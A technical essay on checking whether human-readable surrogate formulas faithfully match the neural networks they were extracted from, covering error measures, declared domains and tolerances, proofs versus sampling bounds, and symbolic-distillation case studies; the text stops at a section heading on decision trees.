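# Verifying that a human-readable surrogate matches the neural network it was extracted from

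## What it means for a readable formula to match a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network often predicts well, but a person can rarely tell what it does by looking at the weights. Some researchers therefore look for a surrogate, a second function that behaves like the network and that a person can read, such as a closed formula, a small decision tree or a short program. There are several families of methods for extracting surrogates from networks.

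*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes the appeal of a surrogate as letting a user reason with it directly instead of querying the network. This works only as far as the surrogate behaves like the network. If someone has verified the surrogate, a reader can apply conclusions from the formula to the network, up to a known error. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, includes a version of this idea in which engineers distil what a network has learned into code they can formally verify.

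### Two functions on the same inputs

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to every result. That function is often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. However many layers there are, the whole network is one function from input lists to output lists. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) write this function as f: ℝᴵ → ℝᴼ, with I inputs and O outputs. The surrogate g is another function on the same inputs. Whether g matches f, in the sense used here, depends only on their outputs, so g does not have to resemble the inside of f.

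A very small network is enough to show most of the difficulties. It has one input, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = 0.5·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between 0 and 1.

The candidate surrogate is g(x) = x².

Up to x = 0.5, the second unit outputs zero, so f(x) = 0.5x. Above 0.5, both units are active and f(x) = 0.5x + (x − 0.5) = 1.5x − 0.5. The graph of f is two straight segments, from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.25) and on to (1, 1), while g is a parabola through the same three points.

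The discrepancy at an input x is f(x) − g(x). On each half of the interval, completing the square gives it in a convenient form:

- for x from 0 to 0.5: 0.5x − x² = 1/16 − (x − 0.25)²
- for x from 0.5 to 1: 1.5x − 0.5 − x² = 1/16 − (x − 0.75)²

A square is never negative, so the discrepancy is at most 1/16, and it reaches 1/16 where the square is zero, at x = 0.25 and x = 0.75. The discrepancy is also never negative on [0, 1], because the straight segments lie on or above the parabola. The largest absolute discrepancy is therefore 1/16, or 0.0625.

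| x | f(x) | g(x) | f(x) − g(x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who tests the formula at 0, 0.5 and 1 will measure zero error at all three points. These are natural points to try (both ends and the middle), but they are the only points in the domain where the two functions agree.

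The example comes from approximation theory, which starts with a formula and builds a network to match it. In *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, Yarotsky (2016) built ReLU networks to approximate the parabola x². His network f_m joins 2^m + 1 evenly spaced points of the parabola with straight lines, and its largest error is 2^(−2m−2). The running example is his case m = 1, where the largest error is 2⁻⁴ = 1/16. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) gets the same value from the textbook formula for linear interpolation, which multiplies the squared spacing by the largest second derivative and divides by 8, giving (1/2)² · 2/8 = 1/16. That formula depends on the curvature of x² as well as the spacing, so the points of agreement alone would not have been enough to produce a bound.

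### Several ways to be close

The worst-case error is the largest absolute discrepancy over every input under consideration, max |f(x) − g(x)|. Yarotsky uses "approximation error" to mean this quantity. Teuber and colleagues call two networks ε-equivalent on a set of inputs X if their outputs differ by less than a tolerance ε at every point of X. (If there are several outputs, the difference is a vector, and one also has to choose how to measure its length.) Their inequality is strict, so f and g would fail at ε = 1/16 and pass at any larger value. Letting a discrepancy equal to the tolerance pass is more convenient and fits the rest of the vocabulary here.

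The average error can be much smaller than the worst-case error. In the example, the two are fairly close. If every x in [0, 1] is equally likely, the mean absolute discrepancy is 1/24, about 0.042, which is not far below the worst case. But adding to f a triangular spike of height 1 and width 0.001, which takes three more ReLU units, raises the average by only 0.0005 while raising the worst-case error to at least 1.

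Most published figures for surrogates are averages, generally called fidelity. For functions with numerical outputs, the usual choice is R², the share of the variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) writes it as 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)), where E is the average over inputs and Var the variance. For the running example with uniform inputs, R² is about 0.976, which is a good match for many purposes. But at x = 0.25 the formula gives half of what the network gives, and the ratio g(x)/f(x) = 2x approaches zero as x does. The same surrogate is therefore a bad match for someone who cares about relative error.

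A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score, and this choice often matters more than the scores themselves. Teuber and colleagues call two networks Top-1 equivalent on X if they pick the same class at every point of X. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) studies how an attacker can copy a network by querying it. It uses an averaged version of this criterion, the probability that both models assign the same label to an input drawn from a chosen distribution.

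A formula can make the same decisions as a network even when their outputs differ, and close outputs do not guarantee the same decisions. Suppose a system accepts an input when the output is at least 0.25. The network and the formula both reach 0.25 at x = 0.5, so they make identical decisions on the whole interval despite the error of 1/16. If the threshold is 0.1 instead, the network accepts from x = 0.2 but the formula only from about x = 0.316, so they disagree on more than a tenth of the inputs.

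A formula can also be required to match the network in how the output changes with an input, which is often what people want to learn from an explanation. At x = 0.25, where the outputs are furthest apart, both functions have slope 0.5. At x = 0, where the outputs are equal, the network rises at a rate of 0.5 and the parabola is flat. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) studies open language models as stand-ins for closed ones and finds a related gap at this much larger scale. Agreement in predictions did not imply agreement in attributions, which measure how much each part of the input contributes to the output. The paper recommends validating a surrogate at the level of analysis one intends to perform, which seems right for formulas too.

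### Domain, measure and tolerance

A claim that g matches f also needs a declared domain, the set of inputs that the claim covers, because the worst-case error between the same two functions depends on it. In the example, that error is 1/16 on [0, 1]. On [0, 2] it is 1.5, because f(2) = 2.5 and g(2) = 4. On [−1, 1] it is 1, because at −1 the network outputs 0 and the formula gives 1. On [0.45, 0.55] it is 0.0225.

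For a network with many inputs, the domain is often a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. Vidal and Ferry describe options between agreement on a finite list of points and agreement over the entire input space, such as agreement over regions that are plausible given the data. The choice of domain also separates local surrogates, which only aim to match the network near one input, from global ones. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends that users of local surrogates report both how they defined the neighbourhood and what fraction of test cases had an acceptable local fit.

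Finally, whether a formula matches a network depends on the tolerance. On [0, 1], the claim that x² matches the network is true with a tolerance of 0.07 and false with a tolerance of 0.05. A tolerance of zero would require the same output for every possible input, which Jagielski and colleagues call functional equivalence. This is achievable for some kinds of model. For example, Vidal and Ferry describe an algorithm that compiles an ensemble of decision trees into a single tree with identical predictions everywhere. But a smooth nonlinear formula cannot exactly match a ReLU network, because the network is piecewise linear. A parabola, for instance, cannot coincide with a straight line on any interval.

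The claim that a formula matches a network is incomplete without a domain, a measure and a tolerance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets a similar requirement for interpretability research in general. It treats every explanation of a network as a surrogate and asks researchers to state which questions the surrogate should answer and how often each comes up, which kinds of surrogate they allow, and how they measure error. The paper concedes that the right choices depend on the purpose, and that a researcher can make choices that favour a preferred explanation. It recommends disclosing them so that readers can at least see what the researcher assumed.

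### Measurement, probability and proof

Two people can make the same claim, with the same domain, measure and tolerance, on very different evidence.

The weakest kind of support is a measurement on examples, in which someone evaluates f and g on a list of inputs and reports the results. The results apply only to those inputs, and extending them to others is a guess, though perhaps a good one. Vidal and Ferry call surrogates that only have to agree with the network on a finite set "empirical surrogates" and note that these are the most common.

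A probabilistic claim is based on inputs drawn at random from a declared distribution. The results on those inputs can support a statistical statement such as "with 95% confidence, the discrepancy exceeds 0.07 on at most 1% of inputs". Such a statement also covers untested inputs, but it allows exceptions, usually without limiting their size, and it holds only for the distribution that was sampled.

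A proof covers every input in the domain. The two completed squares above are such a proof for the running example, and they took two lines only because both functions are simple. A certificate is a sound proof that the discrepancy stays within a stated tolerance on a declared domain.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a finer scale of eleven levels for verifying AI systems, and counts only Levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. Level 1 is ad-hoc testing. At Level 8, the verifier comes with a formula for how much of the space of possibilities a finite run has left uncovered. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, meaning one that the true probability never exceeds. A formal proof that the probability is zero qualifies. Level 10 adds that humans can read and check the proof. A confidence statement from random sampling falls short of Level 9 because its bound has a stated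 chance of being wrong.

### Sound, complete and neither

Programs that search for such proofs differ in what their output guarantees. A bound on the worst-case error is sound if the true worst-case error does not exceed it. In the running example, both functions stay between 0 and 1 on the domain, so 1 is a sound bound on their difference, though too loose to be of much use. The smallest sound bound is 1/16.

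Suppose the discrepancy stays within 0.07, but a verifier cannot confirm this because it has only proved a bound of 1. *FAME* (2026), which describes a method for producing formally guaranteed explanations of network decisions, calls this the "don't know" state. It results from over-approximation, in which the verifier encloses the possible outputs in a larger set that is easier to compute.

Now suppose the claimed tolerance is 0.05. The input x = 0.25 refutes the claim, because the discrepancy there is 0.0625. An input where the two functions differ by more than the tolerance is called a counterexample. A method is complete if, given enough time, it either proves a true claim or finds a counterexample to a false one, but the definition sets no limit on how long this takes.

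Counterexamples are easier to check than proofs, because anyone can run both functions on a single input. The organisers of an annual contest for network verifiers rely on this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that nobody generally knows the right answers in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that outputs "violated" must supply an input that the organisers can run. A correct result earns 10 points whether the property holds or is violated, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong result loses 150 points.

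Rounding can affect even this check. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but a computer rounds when it evaluates the network. In the 2026 contest, the organisers accepted a counterexample as fully valid only if its input and the output from a fixed reference program met the specification without any tolerance. If the output met it only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool kept its points, but its counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the result in borderline cases can still depend on the details of execution. The claim that f and g differ by at most 1/16 is such a case. It is true by algebra, but the bound is tight enough that rounding could push a computed difference above 1/16.

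To draw conclusions about untested inputs from tested ones, we need to know something about how fast the functions can change. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit change in input. On [0, 1], it is 1.5 for the network (the slope of its steeper segment) and 2 for the parabola (its slope at x = 1), but only 0.5 for the discrepancy, because the two functions mostly rise together. The constant also depends on the domain. For x², it doubles to 4 on [0, 2], and no finite constant exists on the whole real line. Without a limit on the rate of change, the discrepancy could be any size between the tested inputs 0, 0.5 and 1, even though it is zero at all three.

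### Matching the network and being right about the world

So far we have compared the surrogate g only with the network f, which doesn't show whether f is accurate. If the target is x², g is exact and f is off by up to 1/16. If the target is instead the pair of straight segments, f is exact and g is off by up to 1/16. The discrepancy between f and g is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which target is correct.

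Jagielski and colleagues distinguish fidelity from accuracy. An accurate copy of a classifier labels inputs correctly, while a faithful copy gives the same labels as the original, including its mistakes. The two aims therefore conflict for any network that makes mistakes.

Eshbaugh measured the gap on real data by training a small network to predict medical insurance costs and fitting a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula reproduced those predictions with an R² of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network scored 0.87 and the formula scored 0.67, which is worse than the 0.78 of a linear model fitted directly to the data. The size of this last difference is a little odd, because two linear formulas can differ only if the network's errors have a linear component or if the samples used for the fits and the scores differed. Eshbaugh gives no error bars, and I would not read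 much into the exact values, but it should be possible for a formula fitted to a network to predict the costs worse than one fitted to the data.

His experiment with Californian house prices also tests both models outside the network's training range. He trained the network on the middle 80% of the income range and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and in the top 10% of incomes. Yet it predicted prices clearly worse than the network did in the middle range, and better in the top 10%.

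## How readable surrogates are extracted and how their fit is reported

Eshbaugh's surrogates were linear formulas, and ordinary regression finds the best linear formula in one step. If the formula need not be linear, its shape has to be found as well as its constants. Symbolic regression does this by searching for short mathematical expressions that fit given input-output pairs. When a trained network supplies the outputs, the resulting expression is a surrogate for the network, and the procedure is called symbolic distillation. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) describes a general routine for symbolic distillation and presents a software package of the same name, which works on networks written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library.

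### From recorded outputs to a formula

The user picks a component of the trained network, which can be one layer or the whole network, and runs sample data through it. SymTorch records the component's inputs and outputs. If there are several outputs, each gets its own formula.

SymTorch then passes the recorded pairs to PySR, a symbolic regression program. PySR treats an expression as a tree of operators, variables and constants, and the number of nodes is its complexity, so x·x + 1 has complexity 5. By default, SymTorch allows addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines and exponentials, and counts each of the last two as three nodes. PySR keeps several populations of expressions. It runs small tournaments, usually between two expressions, and tends to select the more accurate and shorter one. It copies the winner and alters the copy by changing, adding or deleting a node, or by swapping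 branches with another expression. Between rounds, it simplifies expressions, tunes constants and moves some expressions to other populations. The search is heuristic, so it may miss a better formula of the same length.

The output is a list with the best expression found at each complexity, known as a Pareto front. To choose from it, PySR gives entry j the score

−log(loss_j / loss_{j−1}) / (complexity_j − complexity_{j−1}),

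which is the relative drop in error per extra node. Tan and colleagues print such a list for a network trained on simulated particles that exert an inverse-square force on each other. The component in question computes how one particle affects another. Some of its entries, with scores worked out from the printed losses, are:

| Complexity | Loss | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0888 | none |
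| 10 | 0.0843 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The formula at complexity 18 has the best score. It has the right form for the force law, with a mass times a displacement divided by r³. But the score only compares neighbouring entries and doesn't check the loss against a tolerance. The selected formula's loss is still about a seventh of a plain constant's.

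Finally, SymTorch can replace the component with the formula, and the user can continue training the network's remaining weights. The resulting hybrid is no longer the network that the formula came from, so claims about the original network need a comparison with that network.

In many of the paper's successes, the method recovered a known law. For the heat equation, Tan and colleagues trained a network on ten data points plus a penalty for violating the equation, then sampled it at 5,000 inputs. The search took about five minutes on a laptop processor and gave sin(3.144x)·e^(−1.981t). The true solution is sin(πx)·e^(−1.974t). The two are close, but this comparison tests the formula against the physics, not against the network.

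### A formula that beats its network

The Lorenz system is a set of three differential equations with chaotic solutions. Tan and colleagues simulated one long trajectory, mixed its three coordinates into ten observed quantities, and trained a network to predict the rates of change of those ten quantities. The network compresses the ten quantities to three, applies a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, and expands the result to ten again. They distilled the ReLU network into three polynomial formulas.

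The network's mean squared error against the true rates was 8.18 on the unseen second half of the same trajectory, compared with 15.65 with the formulas in place. Retraining the outer layers reduced the error with the formulas to 12.66. Across 200 new trajectories with random starting points, however, the formulas predicted substantially better than the network. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to its single training trajectory.

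These errors are all measured against the Lorenz system, but they still bound the difference between the formulas and the network. The root-mean-square errors on the test half are 2.86 and 3.96, so by the triangle inequality the root-mean-square difference between the two is between 1.1 and 6.8. The true rates have a standard deviation of about 93, so the formulas and the network agree closely on average on this trajectory. They can't agree closely on the new trajectories, where the network's error is much larger than the formulas'. Some of that gap may come from small differences that grow over time, as they do in chaotic systems. Even so, someone who read the formulas as a description of the network would wrongly expect the network to do well from new starting points.

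In the language-model experiment, too, the measurement differs from what a reader of the formula might want to know. Tan and colleagues took Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, and replaced some of its MLP blocks (the feed-forward parts of the layers) with formulas. A block takes 1,536 numbers as input, too many for symbolic regression, so they first compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8. They measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each actual next token (lower is better). The unmodified model scores about 10.8. As controls, they also ran the model with the original blocks under the same compression, and with the blocks skipped entirely.

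| Blocks affected | Added perplexity: formulas | Compression only | Skipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

With seven blocks replaced, the model ran 18.7% faster. Tan and colleagues conclude that the compression causes most of the loss and the formulas very little. The results support this for up to three blocks. With more replaced, the compressed originals do worse than the formulas fitted to imitate them, so the formulas cannot be close imitations.

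The blocks in the table are also the ones that tolerate replacement best. When Tan and colleagues tried each block separately, compressing the second-layer block raised perplexity by 4.8, and replacing it with formulas raised perplexity by 1,982. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and two models can have the same perplexity and still make different predictions.

### Matching curves and matching gradients

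A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) makes extraction easier because it consists of learned functions of one variable, whose outputs are summed at the nodes. Someone can plot each function and compare its curve with an exponential, a sine and so on. *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Seow, 2026) does this for catastrophe bonds, which stop repaying investors if disaster losses pass a threshold. The procedure prunes weak connections, refines the remaining curves, and then replaces each curve with a named function from a fixed library.

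Seow's final formula has an average relative error of 0.483% on 90,000 held-out simulated prices. This error is measured against the simulated prices rather than the KAN's output. The KAN only learns a correction to an existing closed-form price, so some of the accuracy may come from that starting point. Because each replacement changes a single curve, one can also try to bound the error curve by curve.

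One option for classifiers is to match normalised gradients. The gradient lists how fast the output changes with each input, and scaling it to length 1 leaves only its direction. Suppose the network computes 1/(1 + e^(−h)) for some readable expression h. The gradients of the output and of h then point the same way everywhere, so a search can look for h without knowing the outer function. However, normalising discards all information about scale. The running example has only one input and both functions increase, so x² passes this test on the whole interval above zero, but so would x³.

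### What the usual figures leave out

Mean squared error is the average of (f(x) − g(x))² over the test inputs. For the running example with uniform inputs, it is 1/480. Its square root is 0.046, compared with a worst-case error of 0.0625. Squaring gives large discrepancies more weight, but not enough to reveal a rare one. The narrow spike from the previous section adds less than 0.0004 to the mean squared error.

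Dividing by the variance of the network's output, as R² does, removes the units but makes the figure depend on how much that output varies over the chosen inputs. In the running example, the discrepancy has the same shape on both halves of the interval, but R² is 0.60 on the lower half and 0.96 on the upper half because the network is three times as steep there. On the whole interval, R² is 0.98, higher than on either half.

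Besides the insurance and housing data, Eshbaugh used a synthetic target, x·sin(x) plus noise for x between −4 and 4. The network reached an R² of 0.98 against the data, but the linear surrogate's fidelity to the network was −0.01. The target is symmetric around zero, so the best line is flat and explains none of the variation. The low score rules out only linear formulas, because x·sin(x) is itself a readable formula.

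In Eshbaugh's housing experiment, fidelity fell from about 0.65 in the middle of the income range to 0.29 in the lowest tenth. He attributes this to the network behaving in a strongly nonlinear way at low incomes. It could also be partly because the network's outputs vary less there. The surrogate's typical error in predicting the actual prices was slightly smaller in the lowest tenth (0.676) than in the middle range (0.718).

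Percentage agreement is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate and the network predict the same class. It doesn't measure how confident either model is, and it can be high for trivial reasons. If the network outputs "no" for 99% of test inputs, a surrogate that always outputs "no" agrees with it on 99% of them.

Different measures can also rank surrogates differently. Tan and colleagues compare two local surrogates: LIME, which fits a linear model around one input, and SLIME, which fits a formula by symbolic regression. For one record in the Adult dataset, SLIME was closer to the network's probabilities at the record itself. But over the surrounding neighbourhood, SLIME's cross-entropy, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, was 15.9, compared with 1.2 for LIME. Each surrogate agreed with the network's decisions in that neighbourhood only 32% of the time.

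On the housing data, SLIME beat LIME at all five test points, but its R² was negative at three of them, where a constant would have fitted better.

None of these averages would catch an isolated failure. Tan and colleagues asked a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers, and distilled its answers. The plain product x₀x₁ was on PySR's list, but the scoring rule preferred

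x₁·(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin(x₀))).

For most values of x₀ the fraction is tiny. But at x₀ = 132 the denominator is within 0.01 of zero, even allowing for the rounding of the printed constants. The fraction therefore exceeds 100 in absolute value, and the formula misses the correct product by more than 100·x₁. Unless the language model makes a similar error at 132, the surrogate is far off there, and a test set without that number would not reveal it.

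### Good fit on familiar inputs

A larger test set helps only if it contains the kinds of input that matter. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of balanced brackets nested up to ten levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the matching opening one, which it does by comparing internal vectors called keys and queries. They simplified these vectors, for example by keeping only the few directions in which the vectors vary most.

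With only four directions, the simplified model agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns that occurred in training. On new patterns, it deviated considerably from the original, which was still almost perfect. Another simplification, which made the model attend only to the best-matching bracket, was faithful on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it slightly outperformed the original.

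The effect also appeared in four-layer models trained to complete Java code. Simplifying one attention head, a part of the model that seems to copy earlier words, lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in other programming languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no noticeable drop, so unfamiliar inputs do not always produce a gap.

Friedman and colleagues' simplified models are still transformers, not formulas, so they provide indirect evidence about readable surrogates. The Lorenz case is more direct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites later reports of the same problem in other kinds of explanation, including circuits (subnetworks that supposedly carry out one behaviour) and sparse autoencoders (which break a network's internal activity into separate features).

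The paper argues that the problem arises because the evidence often fits several incompatible explanations equally well. In the running example, the formula x² + c·x(x − 0.5)(x − 1) agrees with the network at 0, 0.5 and 1 for every value of c, but with a large c it is far off at most other inputs. The paper distinguishes this ambiguity from ordinary sampling noise, which more data of the same kind would reduce. Choosing among the candidates requires either new kinds of questions or a narrower class of allowed explanations, and even a preference for simplicity may leave several candidates.

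In a 2009 study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and obtained statistically significant "responses" from a standard analysis. The equivalent control for a neural network is to repeat the analysis on the same architecture with random weights. If short formulas fit random networks as well as they fit the trained one, a high R² is no evidence that training produced a simple rule. Twenty random networks are enough for a test at the 5% level, because the smallest attainable p-value is then 1/21.

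This control concerns how to interpret a good fit, and a formula that matches a random network still matches it. A worst-case bound also makes having several candidate formulas less of a problem. If two formulas are both within ε of the network on the declared domain, they are within 2ε of each other there, even if they are written very differently.

### Why short and exact rarely coincide

Every ReLU network has an exact description as a list of input regions with a linear formula for each. Each unit is either on or off, and once we know which units are on, the computation is linear. The running example's list is easy to read because it has only two entries, one for each straight segment.

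Such lists grow quickly. One layer of n units on d inputs can divide the input space into as many as C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k units from n. For the first layer of the Lorenz network, with 64 units and 3 inputs, the limit is 43,745, and the next layer can divide each of these regions again. For a layer with 128 units and 8 inputs, as in Eshbaugh's housing network, the limit is about 1.5 trillion. Trained networks may use far fewer regions than the limit, but even a thousandth of 1.5 trillion is 1.5 billion, which is too many for a person to read.

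Yarotsky's network f_m, which approximates the parabola, can be described exactly by a list of its linear pieces or approximately by the formula x². The network has 2^m pieces, although it needs only a number of units proportional to m. At m = 10 the exact list has 1,024 entries. The formula has a handful of symbols and differs from the network by at most 2⁻²², or about 0.00000024, so few people would choose the list over it.

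In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) tries to show that this conflict is unavoidable. He measures length by Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. His main theorem states that any explanation g shorter than K(f) by more than a fixed constant must differ from f on at least one input. This follows directly from the definition, because if g gave the same output as f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also be a program for f.

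But K(f) can be much smaller than the network. A network with a million weights might compute 0.5x, and the formula 0.5x would then be an exact surrogate. There is also no general way to compute K(f), so we cannot use the theorem to determine whether a particular formula is too short.

Rao's lower bound on the worst-case error doesn't establish how large the error is. The bound is the smallest possible distance between the network's output f(x) and any other output value. For a classifier, where a wrong class counts as an error of 1 and a right one as 0, this means the surrogate makes at least one wrong decision. For real-valued outputs the bound is zero, because other real numbers lie arbitrarily close to f(x).

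Some of Rao's stronger claims are false as he states them. He claims that an explanation that is too short also has a positive average error, even when the inputs come from only part of the domain. The running example contradicts this, because the formula 0.5x is exact for inputs between 0 and 0.5 even though it leaves out the rest of the network. He also claims that for almost every random yes/no function of n bits, any explanation shorter than about 2ⁿ − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But an explanation that stores the correct answer for 60% of the inputs and guesses "no" for the others takes about 0.6·2ⁿ bits and is wrong on only about 20% of the inputs. His proof works for explanations shorter than about 0.18·2ⁿ bits.

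For some functions with a known Lipschitz constant L, the necessary length of a surrogate grows exponentially with the number of inputs d. Rao claims this for every such function, but a constant function has a very short exact description. Dividing the unit cube into mᵈ cells and giving each cell a small bump of height L/(2m), pointing either up or down, produces 2^(mᵈ) functions. No surrogate can be within less than L/(2m) of two of them, so some need descriptions of roughly mᵈ bits at that accuracy. A given trained network need not be one of these hard functions.

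The exception for partial domains is useful because shrinking the declared domain is a legitimate way to make a short formula accurate, although an accurate surrogate for a tiny region may not tell anyone much. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) took a network with two input features, drew 2,000 points from a circle around one point, and fitted a linear classifier to the network's decisions there. Agreement rose as they shrank the circle, then levelled off. The coefficient of one feature also changed from positive to negative, so a reader would draw opposite conclusions about that feature from the large circle and the small one.

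When a curved formula approximates a network on an interval where the network is linear, the worst-case error is at least cw²/16, where w is the interval's width and c is a positive lower bound on the formula's second derivative there. The bound comes from comparing the sum of each function's values at the two endpoints with twice its value at the midpoint. The first minus the second is zero for the network and at least cw²/4 for the formula. The sum of the formula's errors at the endpoints, minus twice its error at the midpoint, is therefore at least cw²/4, so at least one of the three errors has size cw²/16 or more.

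In the running example, c = 2 and w = 1/2, which gives 1/32. The formula x² + 1/32 has exactly this worst-case error, half that of x², and no other constant does better. Any formula like this for a ReLU network will have some error, so its users need a bound on that error over the declared domain.

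## Checking agreement at sampled inputs

The easiest way to learn about that error is to run the network and the formula on the same inputs and compare their outputs. Both are usually quick to evaluate, so a test can cover thousands or millions of inputs. How much the tester can infer from the results about untested inputs depends on how the tested ones were chosen and on what else is known about the two functions.

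### What a clean test shows

A fixed formula and the network disagree at an input if the discrepancy between them exceeds a given tolerance or, for classifiers, if they pick different classes. The disagreement rate p is the probability that they disagree at an input drawn from a given probability distribution over the declared domain.

If the surrogate and the network disagree on a random input with probability p, the chance that they agree on all N independently drawn inputs is (1 − p)^N. This chance falls to 5% at p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is nearly 3/N because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So after N samples without a disagreement, 3/N is an upper bound on p with 95% confidence. For 3,000 samples, the bound is 0.1%. One disagreement among the N samples raises the bound to about 4.7/N, and two raise it to about 6.3/N.

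The 95% means that if many people each tested a formula with a disagreement rate above 0.1%, fewer than one in twenty of them would see agreement on all 3,000 inputs. A formula that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of having a disagreement rate of 0.1% or less, because that chance also depends on how common such formulas are among those tested.

This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of its inputs, and the tester doesn't need to choose a tolerance in advance. With 95% confidence, the surrogate and the network differ by more than the largest discrepancy found among N samples on at most 3/N of the inputs, because otherwise all N samples would have missed the worst 3/N of the domain.

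In the running example, the network and x² differ by more than 0.05 on about 45% of the interval. Checking three uniformly random inputs therefore reveals a violation of the 0.05 tolerance with probability 83%, but checking 0, 0.5 and 1 never does.

Rare failures are harder to find. Suppose the network also has the spike of height 1 and width 0.001, centred at x = 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.07, the functions now disagree on about 0.093% of inputs, and a test with 3,000 samples misses the spike about 6% of the time. A test that misses it supports the statement "the discrepancy exceeds 0.07 on at most 0.1% of inputs", which is true of this network even though its worst-case error is 1.

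If users later supply inputs from a different distribution, the disagreement rate is at most ten times as high, provided that no region is more than ten times as likely as it was before. There is no such bound if the new distribution includes regions that the old one never reached.

### Why the samples must be fresh

Symbolic regression picks a formula because it fits the recorded outputs, so good agreement with those outputs is partly a result of the selection. Suppose a search over 10^15 formulas, the number of 15-symbol strings from a ten-symbol alphabet, returns one that agrees with the network at all 3,000 recorded inputs. A formula that disagrees with the network on 1% of inputs passes this test with probability 8 × 10^−14. But if all 10^15 formulas were that bad, about 80 would still pass on average, and the search would return one of them.

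To get a guarantee from the same data, the sample has to be large enough that probably no bad formula passes. Let H be the set of formulas that the search could return, and call a formula bad if its disagreement rate exceeds ε. Each bad formula passes N samples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). The probability that at least one of them passes is at most the sum of these probabilities, |H|·e^(−εN). Keeping this below δ requires

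N ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For 10^15 formulas, ln|H| is about 34.5. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, the search needs about 37,500 samples, compared with 3,000 for a formula fixed in advance. H has to include every formula the search could have returned, not only the ones it tried. Each adjustable constant stored as a 32-bit number multiplies the size of H by up to 2^32 and adds about 22,000 samples.

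It is usually easier to test the chosen formula on 3,000 new inputs. The network supplies the labels, so labelling new inputs takes only the time to run it. Measuring real-world accuracy would require other labelled data, and there may be none to spare.

The same problem returns if the formula fails and the tester keeps trying new ones until one passes. Neider and Ghosh (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, handle this by making each test stricter than the last. Their program, pacX, searches for a logical formula that describes when a classifier picks a given class within a region chosen by the user. In round i it draws a new random test set of (i·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε inputs, rounded up. If the formula fails on any of them, the failures become examples for the next formula to fit. A bad formula passes round i with probability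 at most δ/2^i, so the probabilities sum to less than δ however many rounds there are.

With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, the first round needs 3,689 samples and the tenth needs 9,928. The first seven rounds together need more than the 37,500 samples that would have covered all 10^15 formulas at once, though a program can use fewer by ending a failing round as soon as it finds a disagreement. In return, pacX doesn't need a finite set of formulas, but without one it may never stop.

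Neider and Ghosh count only disagreements inside the user's region, but they measure their probability over the whole distribution. If the region has probability below ε, every formula satisfies the guarantee, including one that is wrong throughout the region. The tester can avoid this by drawing the samples from inside the region.

Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, searched for several readable surrogates at once. For one example, a monitor that decides when an aircraft can trust its camera while taxiing, they extracted decision diagrams, a generalisation of decision trees. The diagrams had accuracies of 0.61, 0.90 and 0.94, measured on the samples that had guided the search. The less accurate ones score better on simplicity and on the user's preferred features. They chose the sample size to give a statistical guarantee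 that the diagrams are near-optimal, but this only means close to the best diagram of the allowed size, which may itself be a poor match.

### A guarantee for decision trees

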